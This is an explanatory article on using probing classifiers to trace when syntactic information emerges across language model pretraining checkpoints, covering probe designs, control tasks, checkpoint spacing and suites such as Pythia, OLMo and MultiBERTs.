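# Probing for syntax across language model pretraining checkpoints

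## Syntax, probes and training checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. Its training text has no labels for nouns or subjects, yet the finished model's internal states carry a good deal of information about grammar. To find out when that information appears, researchers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and test each one with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a linguistic label from the model's internal states. They then plot the probe's scores over the course of training. It is unclear how much these scores reveal about the model's own use of grammar, because a probe may find information that the model never uses.

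### Learning to predict words

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives the example of "preposterous", which might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous". Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model only predicts tokens.

After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the next token in the text is "are", the loss at this point is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "are". This is one bit if that probability was a half and two bits if it was a quarter. Gradient descent then shifts all the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of text. Each such update is called a step. At step 0 the weights are usually random numbers. Most of the models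 that Chang and Bergen surveyed were trained for 100,000 to a million steps, with 100,000 to 4 million tokens per step. Step 10,000 of one model can therefore come after forty times as much text as step 10,000 of another.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the oldest design covered here, reads tokens one at a time and carries a fixed-size state from each to the next. A masked model such as BERT, ALBERT or RoBERTa learns to fill in tokens hidden at random positions during training, and can use the tokens on both sides of each gap. An autoregressive model such as Pythia or OLMo predicts each token from the tokens before it.

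These masked and autoregressive models are all Transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token enters as an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then turns every token's list into a new one, called a hidden state. The three occurrences of "the" in the example (ignoring the capital) start from the same embedding, but by the middle of the stack they have three different hidden states, because the layers have mixed in information about position and the other words.

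Attention heads do the mixing between words. Each layer has several of them working in parallel. A head computes three vectors from each token's hidden state, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and token $i$ then takes in a weighted sum of the value vectors, with weights

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. If $a_{ij}$ is large, head and token "attend" to token $j$. In some heads the large weights fall on a word's grammatical neighbours, which is one reason why students of syntax look at attention as well as at hidden states.

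In an autoregressive model, the attention weights on later tokens are zero, so the hidden state over "keys" contains no information from "are" or "table", whereas in BERT it can. This matters when a label depends on the words that follow. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the example "love is blind", where only the words after "love" show that it is a noun. A masked model can encode this in the hidden state of "love", but an autoregressive model has processed only one ambiguous word at that point.

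### Four descriptions of one sentence

The labels that probes predict come from annotated text. Much of it follows Universal Dependencies, a common annotation scheme for many languages, which Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Dependencies v2*, describe. The scheme has 17 part-of-speech tags, among them NOUN, DET for determiners, ADP for prepositions and AUX for auxiliaries. It also gives every sentence a dependency parse, a tree in which each word hangs from one other word, its syntactic head, by one of 37 types of relation. (A syntactic head is a word and an attention head is a part of a network. The two have only the name in common.) The example comes out like this:

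| Word | Tag | Syntactic head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | DET | keys | det (determiner) |
| keys | NOUN | table | nsubj (subject) |
| to | ADP | cabinet | case (preposition) |
| the | DET | cabinet | det |
| cabinet | NOUN | keys | nmod (modifier of a noun) |
| are | AUX | table | cop (copula) |
| on | ADP | table | case |
| the | DET | table | det |
| table | NOUN | none | root |

Universal Dependencies' *cop* guideline avoids putting a form of "be" at the root wherever it can, though many readers will expect "are" there. In "Bill is from California", the root is "California", and "is" only links it to its subject. Other schemes differ. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) draw the subject relation directly between "keys" and "are" in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, the source of the sentence about the keys. So a probe's score measures agreement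 with one scheme, and a low score on some relation may reflect the scheme's conventions as much as the model.

Constituents are groups of words that act as units. "The keys to the cabinet" is a noun phrase, which contains the prepositional phrase "to the cabinet", and "are on the table" is a verb phrase. In the probing tasks of *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), the classifier receives the boundaries of a constituent and has to name its type, which is easier than having to find the constituent as well.

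Unlike the other three, subject-verb agreement shows directly in what the model predicts. The verb is "are" because "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" is closer to it. Linzen and colleagues call such an intervening noun an attractor, because the crude rule "agree with the most recent noun" would produce "is" here. They trained an LSTM to guess the verb's number from only the preceding nouns, and it was right about 95% of the time in ordinary text. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, its error rate rose to between 40% and 46%, depending on which nouns it received. An LSTM with access to all the words had an error rate of about 6% on the same kind of sentence. Tests of agreement therefore rely heavily on sentences with attractors. They need no probe, because researchers can compare the probabilities that the model gives to "are" and "is".

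### From a hidden state to a probe trajectory

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formalizes probing. A model $f$ turns a text $x$ into hidden states $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, and a separate classifier $g$ maps them to a linguistic property $z$. In the simplest case, $g$ is linear.

Follow the word "keys" through BERT's smaller version. At some layer its hidden state $h$ is a list of 768 numbers. The probe multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ with 17 rows, one for each tag, and adds a constant for each tag:

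$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The result is 17 probabilities, say 0.93 for NOUN, 0.05 for VERB (as in "she keys in the number") and very little for the rest. Training the probe means adjusting $W$ and $b$, about 13,000 numbers, until the probe assigns high probability to the annotators' tags across many sentences. BERT's weights stay fixed. The researcher then runs new sentences through the same BERT, takes the probe's most probable tag for each word and counts how many are correct. Eight correct tags out of nine on the example would be an accuracy of 89%.

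For a dependency relation the probe needs two hidden states. Given those of "keys" and its syntactic head "table", it should answer nsubj.

Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on what the probe could have scored without the model's training. Three of the nine words in the example are "the", whose tag a probe can learn from the word's identity alone, so a respectable accuracy may involve no grammar. Researchers therefore compare the score with baselines and control tasks. The probe's design also affects the score.

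A model can be probed before its pretraining is finished. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) pretrained a RoBERTa from scratch, saved its weights at intervals and ran the same probing tasks on every checkpoint. If $f_t$ is the model at step $t$ and $g_t$ is the probe trained on its hidden states, the probe trajectory is the score of $g_t$ on $f_t$ as $t$ grows. The task, the labels and the type of probe stay the same, but $W$ and $b$ must be trained afresh at each checkpoint because pretraining keeps changing the hidden states. The direction that separates nouns from verbs at step 10,000 may no longer do so at step 100,000. The curve therefore shows how well a newly trained probe can do at each checkpoint, rather than tracking one fixed detector inside the model.

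Probes can usually decode syntactic labels early in pretraining, and their performance soon levels off, while performance on tests of factual knowledge and common sense improves more slowly and less steadily. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in RoBERTa in 2021, and two 2026 papers found a similar order in newer models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* found that Pythia and OLMo 3 developed syntactic competence before stable representations of meaning. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* found that OLMo-2 acquired well-formed language before the ability to reason with it.

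### Decodable, easy to extract, used

Treating the point where such a curve flattens as the date on which the model learned grammar and began to apply it merges three separate questions. Suppose an autoregressive model has to predict "are" from its hidden state over "cabinet", and a probe recovers from that state that the subject is plural.

The subject's number is then decodable, but this doesn't by itself show that the network learned to encode it during training. Several studies that Belinkov reviews trained probes on networks with random weights and still recovered significant linguistic information. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, and a classifier trained on labelled examples can undo part of the scrambling, so some of what a probe finds at step 50,000 may have been available at step 0.

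Probe accuracy does not measure how easily the probe extracts the information. Two checkpoints can yield the same accuracy even if one needs a more elaborate probe or far more labelled examples. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some hold that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states contain, while others use only linear probes because a powerful one may learn the linguistic task itself. Both positions are reasonable, since they answer different questions. One remedy is to measure codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Accuracy alone can also hide changes during training. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), probes for inflection (singular or plural, past or present) scored high throughout the training of Pythia-6.9B, while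 their margin over a control task with arbitrary labels kept widening.

The hardest of the three questions is whether the model uses the information. If it does, changing "plural" to "singular" inside that hidden state should move probability from "are" to "is", and testing this requires intervening on the model. A probe cannot answer the question because it is trained separately, after the model, so its success does not show what the model's later layers do with the same hidden state. Belinkov treats this as a central limitation of probing and describes an experiment in which a linguistic property had the same value in every training example. The property was therefore useless for the model's task, but a probe could still learn to predict it from the resulting model. However, Belinkov also cites a study in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when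 its codelength was short, so ease of extraction may indicate use better than probe accuracy does.

The wider literature gives further grounds for caution. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformers. Of the 147 studies with probes, 85% reported that they had recovered syntactic information, with little difference from one grammatical phenomenon to another. Tests of what models actually predict do show clear differences, with agreement well ahead of negation, for instance. If probe scores tracked use, the two patterns ought to look more alike. (Publication bias may have inflated the 85%, as the reviewers acknowledge, but it would not obviously produce the mismatch.)

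A model cannot start using information before its hidden states contain it. It can start before a given probe detects the information, if the hidden states store it in a form that a linear map cannot extract. It can also start long after the probe detects it, or never.

### Why the timing matters

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a trained model is a snapshot of a process, and that explaining its behaviour means explaining how training produced it. One of their examples is selective neurons, which respond to a single class of input and once seemed a promising way to understand how networks work. These neurons turned out to harm performance, and a study of the training process identified them as left over from its early stages. Someone who examined only the final checkpoint could easily have mistaken them for useful parts of the network.

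Timing also narrows the search for mechanisms. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes a study of how Pythia models separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million weights, two of the four attention heads in one layer began to attend to the disambiguating word at about the time the model began to tell the senses apart. This suggested, but did not show, that the model used those heads to separate the senses. The researchers then disabled the heads at each checkpoint, and performance fell more than when they disabled random heads, except early in training, when the model could not yet tell the senses apart. The effect was smaller in larger models, probably because other heads did the same job. The study concerns word meaning, but the same method applies to syntax. Researchers can use the curves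 to choose which component to test and at which checkpoints, then test it by intervening on it.

Liu and colleagues hoped to make pretraining more efficient, reasoning that some kinds of knowledge need far fewer updates than a full run provides. But a flat syntax curve is weak grounds for stopping a run. The curve covers only the labels that the probe was trained on, and their own RoBERTa needed more than half of the run to come close to its best scores on most tests of facts and common sense. The curve could help in deciding what to vary. Someone who wants to change how a model acquires grammar, for example by altering the training text, has reason to do it before the curve flattens, and to save checkpoints often enough in that stretch to see whether anything changed.

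## Choosing the models and the checkpoints

Researchers who want a probe trajectory can train a model themselves or download someone else's checkpoints. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, trained their own ALBERT for a million steps, which took eight days on one rented Google TPU and cost about $700. They picked ALBERT because it is small. Its layers share one set of weights, so the model has only 12 million weights in total, and a thousand checkpoints take up roughly 50 GB at four bytes per weight. A thousand checkpoints of BERT, which has 110 million weights, would take up about nine times as much.

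Training a model also gives researchers control over the run. Liu and colleagues cut RoBERTa's batch from 2,048 sequences to 256 and raised the number of steps from 125,000 to a million to get finer-grained observations. They could also repeat the run on other corpora. But each run of this 125-million-weight model took about 15 days on eight TPU cores, and few university groups could train a model with billions of weights in the same way.

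Released checkpoints give researchers access to larger models and let different groups probe the same weights. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes 25 BERTs that differ in pretraining seed, the random number that determines a run's initial weights and data order. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, comes in ten sizes, all trained on the same text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine seeds for each of the five smallest. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models. *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining* (Matsuda and Asahara) tests OLMo-2-7B on dependency parsing in 33 languages, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probes a smaller OLMo-2 and an OLMo-3.

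| Models | Objective | Weights | Runs | Checkpoints | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT (2020) | masked | 12M | 1 | about 1,000 over 1M steps | unknown |
| RoBERTa (2021) | masked | 125M | 1 per corpus | about 62: every 20,000 steps to 1M, more before 12,800 | about 127,000 |
| MultiBERTs (2021) | masked | 110M | 25, of which 5 have intermediate checkpoints | step 0, every 20,000 steps to 200,000, then every 100,000 to 2M | at most 131,000 |
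| Pythia (2023) | autoregressive | 14M to 12B | 1 per size | 154: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 to 143,000 | 2.1M |
| PolyPythias (2025) | autoregressive | 14M to 410M | 10 per size, including the original | as Pythia | 2.1M |
| OLMo-2 1B, early training | autoregressive | 1B | 1 | 37: every 1,000 steps to 36,000 | 2.1M |
| OLMo-2-7B | autoregressive | 7B | 1 | 24 in Matsuda and Asahara's study | 4.2M |
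| OLMo-3 7B, first stage | autoregressive | 7B | 1 | 20 in Reblitz-Richardson's study, to step 1,413,814 | not given per step |

The suites with many seeds contain only small models, and the large models come from single runs. Van der Wal and colleagues mention an exception, ten unreleased Llama-2-7B runs with 21 checkpoints each.

### Spacing

Probing can place the start of a rise in scores only between two checkpoints. The MultiBERTs release has a checkpoint at step 0 and the next at step 20,000. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) found that scores on many tasks had nearly settled by step 20,000. So they retrained five runs from the step-0 weights and saved 29 checkpoints for each seed, at step 10, then every 100 steps to 1,000, then every 1,000 steps. Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

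Checkpoints added to an existing run have to be consistent with the original ones. The MultiBERTs' training text is not public, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues assembled a similar corpus and continued training to step 40,000 to check whether the probe scores lined up with the official ones. The scores did line up, but the directions that the probes found in the hidden states agreed less well, differing by about 60 degrees between the new and official checkpoints, where 90 would mean no overlap. A researcher can therefore compare scores between the two sets of checkpoints, but should compare directions only within one set.

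Having many checkpoints helps only if they fall in the part of training where the change of interest happens. In Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa run, 97% of the overall improvement on the linguistic probes came in the first fifth of training, but about 40 of the 62 checkpoints came after that. Those later checkpoints were useful for the tests of facts and common sense, where the model improved more slowly, but they help little in determining when syntactic knowledge emerges.

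Pythia's early checkpoints double in step number each time, so each gap is the same proportion of the training so far. This spacing is useful when the timing of an event is unknown. In the PolyPythias, probe scores begin to improve at around step 1,000, close to where the spacing changes to a fixed interval of 1,000 steps. About ten checkpoints cover the main rise, which is enough to show its shape but not much about its first few hundred steps.

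Widely spaced checkpoints can hide the order in which probes reach onset. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on OLMo-2 1B, the sentiment probe had its onset at step 2,000 and the probe for local grammatical errors (such as "handed finished the report") at step 6,000. The study's 20 OLMo-3 checkpoints are about 70,000 steps apart on average. At that spacing, both onsets would probably fall before the first trained checkpoint, and their order would be lost.

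The order of events matters most when researchers are testing whether a model uses what a probe can decode. They need checkpoints closer together than the lag they expect between when the information becomes decodable and when the model starts using it. Suppose the checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart, and at the first one after initialization, a probe can decode the subject's number and intervening on it changes the verb. Either result could have appeared first, by up to 20,000 steps.

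The reason not to save and test every checkpoint is the computing resources it takes. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues ran nine tasks on 290 checkpoints, which required 2,610 probes that took 10 to 60 minutes each. Matsuda and Asahara trained a small set of add-on weights at each checkpoint to make the model write out parses, and used about 1,600 GPU-hours on 24 checkpoints. Testing a few widely spaced checkpoints first, then more in the range where the score changes, usually takes less compute.

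### From steps to tokens

The conversion is simple if the batch is known:

$$\text{tokens} = \text{steps} \times \text{sequences per batch} \times \text{tokens per sequence}$$

By step 1,000, OLMo-2-7B has processed about thirty times as much text as Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' BERTs had by step 10,000. OLMo-2-7B processes 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens at each step, or about 4.2 million tokens, which adds up to 4.2 billion over 1,000 steps. The BERTs were trained on batches of 256 sentence pairs. Their corpus had 5.7 billion tokens in 109 million pairs, an average of 52 tokens per pair, so they processed about 13,300 tokens per step and 133 million in 10,000 steps.

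"Early" can therefore mean different things. Step 10,000 is 0.5% of the way through the MultiBERTs' two million steps, while step 1,000 of OLMo-2-7B is about 0.1% of the way through its 3.9 trillion tokens. The BERT checkpoint is later by step number and by share of the run, but it was trained on much less text.

The token count for the official MultiBERTs is less certain. Sellam and colleagues set the sequence length to 512 tokens, so a full batch would hold 131,000 tokens, ten times the figure above. They also allowed up to 80 masked tokens per sequence, which is about right for full sequences, since 15% of 512 is 77. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues estimate that the official runs followed their own lower count because it lies between the smallest and largest possible values, but that is weak evidence. The official checkpoint at step 20,000 may have been trained on 270 million tokens or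 on 2.6 billion.

We can't calculate how many tokens ALBERT had seen at each checkpoint, because Chiang and colleagues give the batch size (512 sequences) but not the sequence length. A masked model also makes fewer predictions per token than an autoregressive one. Only 14% of the tokens in Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' corpus were targets, so the model learned from about 19 million predictions over 133 million tokens, compared with nearly 133 million for an autoregressive model.

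Tokens may not be the right measure of training progress. Van der Wal and colleagues used the same kind of probe on the PolyPythias and found that scores rose mainly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as they had in the retrained BERTs, even though a Pythia step covers nearly 160 times as many tokens. If only the amount of text mattered, Pythia's scores should have risen after far fewer steps. This suggests that the number of updates matters a good deal, but the models also differ in objective, size and learning rate, so the comparison isn't conclusive. A study should report steps, tokens and the length of the full run.

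### Less training or less text

Another design uses separate models, each trained to completion on a different amount of text. A checkpoint taken after 10 million words is partway through its run and has typically been trained on each passage once. A model trained to completion on a 10-million-word corpus has normally made many passes over the same text and finished its learning-rate schedule. Results from the two designs aren't interchangeable, because checkpoints can show how far learning has progressed within a run, while separate models can show how much text is enough.

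Two studies used the MiniBERTas, 12 RoBERTa models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, with three models for each amount of data. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) compared these models with untrained RoBERTas and with the released RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words. Probes for parts of speech, dependencies and constituents reached 90% of their total improvement at about 10 million words.

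Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, in which the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one. Nearly all the improvement on agreement came between 1 million and 10 million words of training data. Improvement on sentences like "Which bikes is John fixing?", where the question word belongs with a distant verb, took up to 100 million words. They attribute this difference to agreement being more local and far more frequent.

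Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, found a slower rise in the same models. They used a structural probe, which fits a linear transformation of the hidden states so that the distances between words match their distances in the dependency tree. The probe's undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) averaged about 56 at 1 million words, 61 at 10 million, 69 at 100 million and 74 at 1 billion. Less than a third of that rise had happened by 10 million words. This figure isn't strictly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 90%, which counts from untrained models. But the gap is large, most likely because reconstructing a whole tree is harder than labelling a relation between two given words, so the amount of text a model needs to learn "syntax" depends on the test.

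More text did not always improve the models' predictions, either. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues found that models with less pretraining did as well as or better than those with more on three of six groups of grammatical tests.

The models trained on 1 million words are also smaller than the rest, with six layers and 45 million weights instead of twelve layers and 125 million, so comparing them with the 10-million-word models mixes the effect of more text with that of a larger model. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues report probing layer 7 in every model. In a six-layer model, that can only be the last layer, if the embeddings count as the first, whereas in the others it is near the middle.

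Liu and colleagues combined the two designs by saving checkpoints from runs on 4, 12 and 36 GB of text. The order of learning was the same on all three. Increasing the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 GB made little difference to the final scores. The 36 GB corpus, which added news and stories, led to faster learning and better results. Variety may have mattered more than quantity, though the largest corpus had more of both.

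### Learning rates and corrupted files

The learning rate scales each update of the weights. In Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' training, it increased for the first 10,000 steps, called the warm-up, and then declined. The probe scores rose during the same 10,000 steps. If the warm-up is linear, the learning rates of the first 1,000 steps add up to a hundredth of the total for the first 10,000. Some of the flat start of the curve may therefore reflect small updates, and some of the later levelling off may reflect the declining learning rate.

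The learning rate schedule can't be the whole explanation, because the directions the probes found also shifted a great deal while the learning rate was still low. ALBERT's warm-up lasted 25,000 steps, and Pythia used yet another schedule, so a difference of a few thousand steps between two suites is weak evidence that one kind of model learns syntax sooner. Retraining the same model with a longer warm-up would show whether the rise also comes later.

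Checkpoint files can contain errors. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studies when decodable information starts to affect a model's output. Xun found a corrupted set of checkpoints for Pythia-2.8B, a model in one of the most widely used suites. According to a community report that Xun cites, the files for steps 0 to 6,300 are byte-for-byte identical. The weights in the standard release were also copied from a second version of the model, which was trained on deduplicated text.

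A probe would give the same score on all of those early files. If they held untrained weights, the onset would appear to come after step 6,300, even if it came earlier. If they held trained weights, the step-0 baseline would be far too high and the model would seem to have learned nothing. Either error would be easy to miss, because flat stretches are common in these curves.

As a safeguard, Xun computes a hash of the weights in every file before using it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice two files have the same hash only if their contents are the same. The weights change at every step of training, so matching hashes for two checkpoints of one run indicate an error. This error can't be detected from file sizes, and the corrupted files load normally.

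Comparing hashes within a run reveals repeated checkpoints, but not a complete set copied from another model, because the copied files all differ from one another. Detecting a copied set requires comparing the hashes with the other model's at the same steps. Recording the exact version of the repository, as Xun did, also helps, since the files behind a checkpoint's name can change after a study is finished.

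## Choosing the syntactic task, the probe and its controls

The same checkpoints can produce a steep curve or an almost flat one, depending on the task, the probe and the number of labelled sentences the probe learns from.

### From tags to trees

Part-of-speech tagging is the most local of the usual tasks, and most of it needs no syntax. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) got 89.9% of tags right by giving each word its most common tag in the training data, ignoring the rest of the sentence. Their sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of English newspaper text with 45 tags, which most of the experiments below also use. This leaves only about ten percentage points of tagging accuracy that could reflect the use of context. Zhang and Bowman also tested supertagging, which has 1,327 tags that describe how a word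 combines with its neighbours (a verb's tag might record that it takes an object on its right and a subject on its left). The same rule scored 71.6% on supertagging, which leaves about 28 points.

Chunking divides a sentence into short, flat phrases. In Liu and colleagues' example, "Shearson works at American Express Co.", "American" is labeled as the start of a noun phrase, and "Express" and "Co." as its continuation. A probe that can recover the part-of-speech tags of a word and the word before it can probably predict many of these labels, because a noun that follows an adjective or another noun usually continues the same phrase.

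In constituent labelling, the first word of a phrase is often enough to predict its label. A phrase that starts with "on" is nearly always a prepositional phrase, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

Labelling a dependency arc has a similar weakness, since the probe receives both the word and its syntactic head. The relation between "the" and "table", for example, is almost certainly det. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues measured how much the two words alone reveal about the label. In English, the uncertainty about the label was 4.48 bits. A probe given only a fixed vector for each word reduced it to 1.00 bit, and a probe given BERT's hidden states reduced it to 0.45 bits.

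Predicting the arc is harder, because the probe has to find a word's syntactic head among all the words in the sentence. The probe can still use position as a shortcut. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that always choosing the next word to the right is correct for 26.3% of words, and a fixed offset does much better for some relations. When the task is to recover the whole tree without directions, linking every word to the next one is a stronger shortcut. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", this chain gets three of the eight links right, those between the articles and their nouns. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) reports that it scores a UUAS of 48.9 on the Penn Treebank, so a score of 50 may reflect little more than word order.

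The literature gives little guidance on which phenomenon to pick, since probing outcomes barely differed between phenomena in the review by Graichen and colleagues. The review only sorted studies into successes, failures and mixed results, which can hide differences of degree. Still, success is clearly the normal outcome for a syntactic probe, so the useful measure is the probe's margin over a shortcut or a control.

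### Probe designs

For labels on single words, the usual choice is the linear probe, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_i + b)$. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts a hidden layer in between:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h_i))$$

where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe respond to combinations of features that a linear probe can only add up. To predict arcs, a bilinear probe scores every word $j$ as the possible syntactic head of word $i$:

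$$p(j \text{ is the head of } i) = \mathrm{softmax}_j(h_j^\top A h_i)$$

All of these need a hidden state from some layer. Liu and colleagues avoided choosing one by letting the probe learn a weight $c_l$ for each layer:

$$\bar{h}_i = \sum_{l} c_l\, h_i^{(l)}$$

This gives one curve for the whole model. But the weights are relearned at each checkpoint, so the information can move from one layer to another without changing the curve.

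Hewitt and Manning's structural probe tests for a whole tree at once. It looks for a matrix $B$ such that the squared distance between two transformed hidden states matches the number of links between the two words in the dependency tree:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{T}(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

Here $d_T$ is the distance in the tree and $|s|$ is the length of sentence $s$. In the example sentence, "are" is two links from "keys" and three from "cabinet", although "cabinet" is right next to it, so a good $B$ would place "are" closer to "keys" than to "cabinet". For a new sentence, the researcher computes the distance between every pair of words and takes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The smaller version of BERT reached a UUAS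 of 79.8 at layer 7, and the larger version reached 82.5. Giving $B$ more than 64 to 128 rows did not improve the results, so the trees fit into a small part of the hidden state.

The structural probe tests a strict hypothesis, that a single linear map turns distances between word vectors into tree distances in every sentence. A checkpoint could encode each word's syntactic head in some other form and still score poorly. An onset measured with this probe therefore marks when that geometry starts to form, and a bilinear or MLP probe might recover the same arcs at earlier checkpoints.

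Clark and colleagues read arcs directly from BERT's 144 attention heads. For each word, they predict the other word that receives the largest attention weight. If a word consists of several tokens, they sum the attention to its tokens and average the attention from them. One head correctly predicted the verb of a direct object 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the best fixed offset. No head did well on all relations, and the best had a UAS of only 34.5. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also tried building spanning trees from the attention weights. They too found specialist heads, but none that parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

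To combine the heads, Clark and colleagues trained two weights for each:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k} w_k\, a^k_{ij} + u_k\, a^k_{ji}\right)$$

where $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $i$ is the syntactic head of word $j$, and $a^k_{ij}$ is the attention from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$. This scored 61. When the weights could also depend on the two words, through fixed vectors from a method called GloVe, the score rose to 77. A small network with only the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words scored 58, so the combined heads without word information were barely ahead of a parser that never used BERT.

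Reading a syntactic relation from a single attention head is attractive for comparing checkpoints because it requires no trained classifier, which could memorize labels. Researchers can either pick the best head at each checkpoint, which shows whether any head tracks the relation at that point, or follow one head back from the final checkpoint, which shows when that head began to track it.

### How powerful should a probe be?

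Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argued that a probe with high accuracy may have learned the task on its own. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "the" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. Pretraining can't have taught the model these tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and remember its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

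They probed ELMo, an LSTM model from 2018 that reads text in both directions. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and an MLP 97.3%. On random tags the linear probe scored 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%, giving selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5. The MLP could therefore have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which disables random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

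The choice of probe is less clear for dependency arcs. The MLP was more accurate than the bilinear probe (92.3% against 89.0%) but had lower selectivity (−0.7 against 6.6). Hewitt and Liang accept that the representations may encode some information about trees in a form that a bilinear probe can't extract.

Pimentel and colleagues took the opposite view. For them, probing means estimating the mutual information between the labels $T$ and the hidden states $R$, which is how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the label:

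$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H_q$ is the probe's average loss on the labels. It can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the best one. They also object to choosing probes by selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximizing selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, although remembering words is part of knowing a language.

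They acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different hidden states, so in principle the sentence could be recovered from them. The hidden states then contain exactly as much information about the sentence's syntax as the sentence itself does. The same reasoning applies to a network with random weights, so a perfect probe with unlimited data would get the same score at every checkpoint from step 0 to the end of training.

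Any rise in a real trajectory must therefore come from syntax becoming easier for a limited probe with limited data to extract. This is a good reason to side with Hewitt and Liang when studying checkpoints, even if Pimentel and colleagues are right about how to measure information. Pimentel and colleagues also recommend more work on ease of extraction but don't define it. The codelength measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) is one attempt to do so.

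Hewitt and Liang's results show how the choice of probe would affect a curve of accuracy across checkpoints. They compared ELMo's first layer with an LSTM layer that had random weights but used ELMo's trained word vectors. On dependency arcs, accuracy was 79.9% on the random layer and 89.7% on the trained one with a bilinear probe, and 86.5% and 92.5% with an MLP. The difference was smaller with the MLP, the stronger probe, because it already scored higher on the random layer. A sensible plan is to draw the main curve with a simple probe and run a stronger one at a few early checkpoints, to see whether the syntactic information was already there in a less accessible form.

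### What the controls rule out

The step-0 baseline is the most direct control, because it uses the same architecture, labels and probe. It also depends heavily on how much data the probe gets. Zhang and Bowman trained MLP probes on an untrained LSTM and on a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. These are their tagging accuracies, for the better layer of each network:

| Training data for the probe | Untrained LSTM | Trained model | Difference |
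|---|---|---|---|
| all (about 50,000 sentences in the dataset) | 93.8% | 96.9% | 3.1 |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 20.3 |

A trajectory between the same two networks would rise by 3 points or by 20, with no change in the models. Zhang and Bowman argue that an untrained network preserves the identity of neighbouring words, and a probe with plenty of data can memorize which combinations go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to predict the neighbouring words, and the untrained network outperformed all the trained ones.

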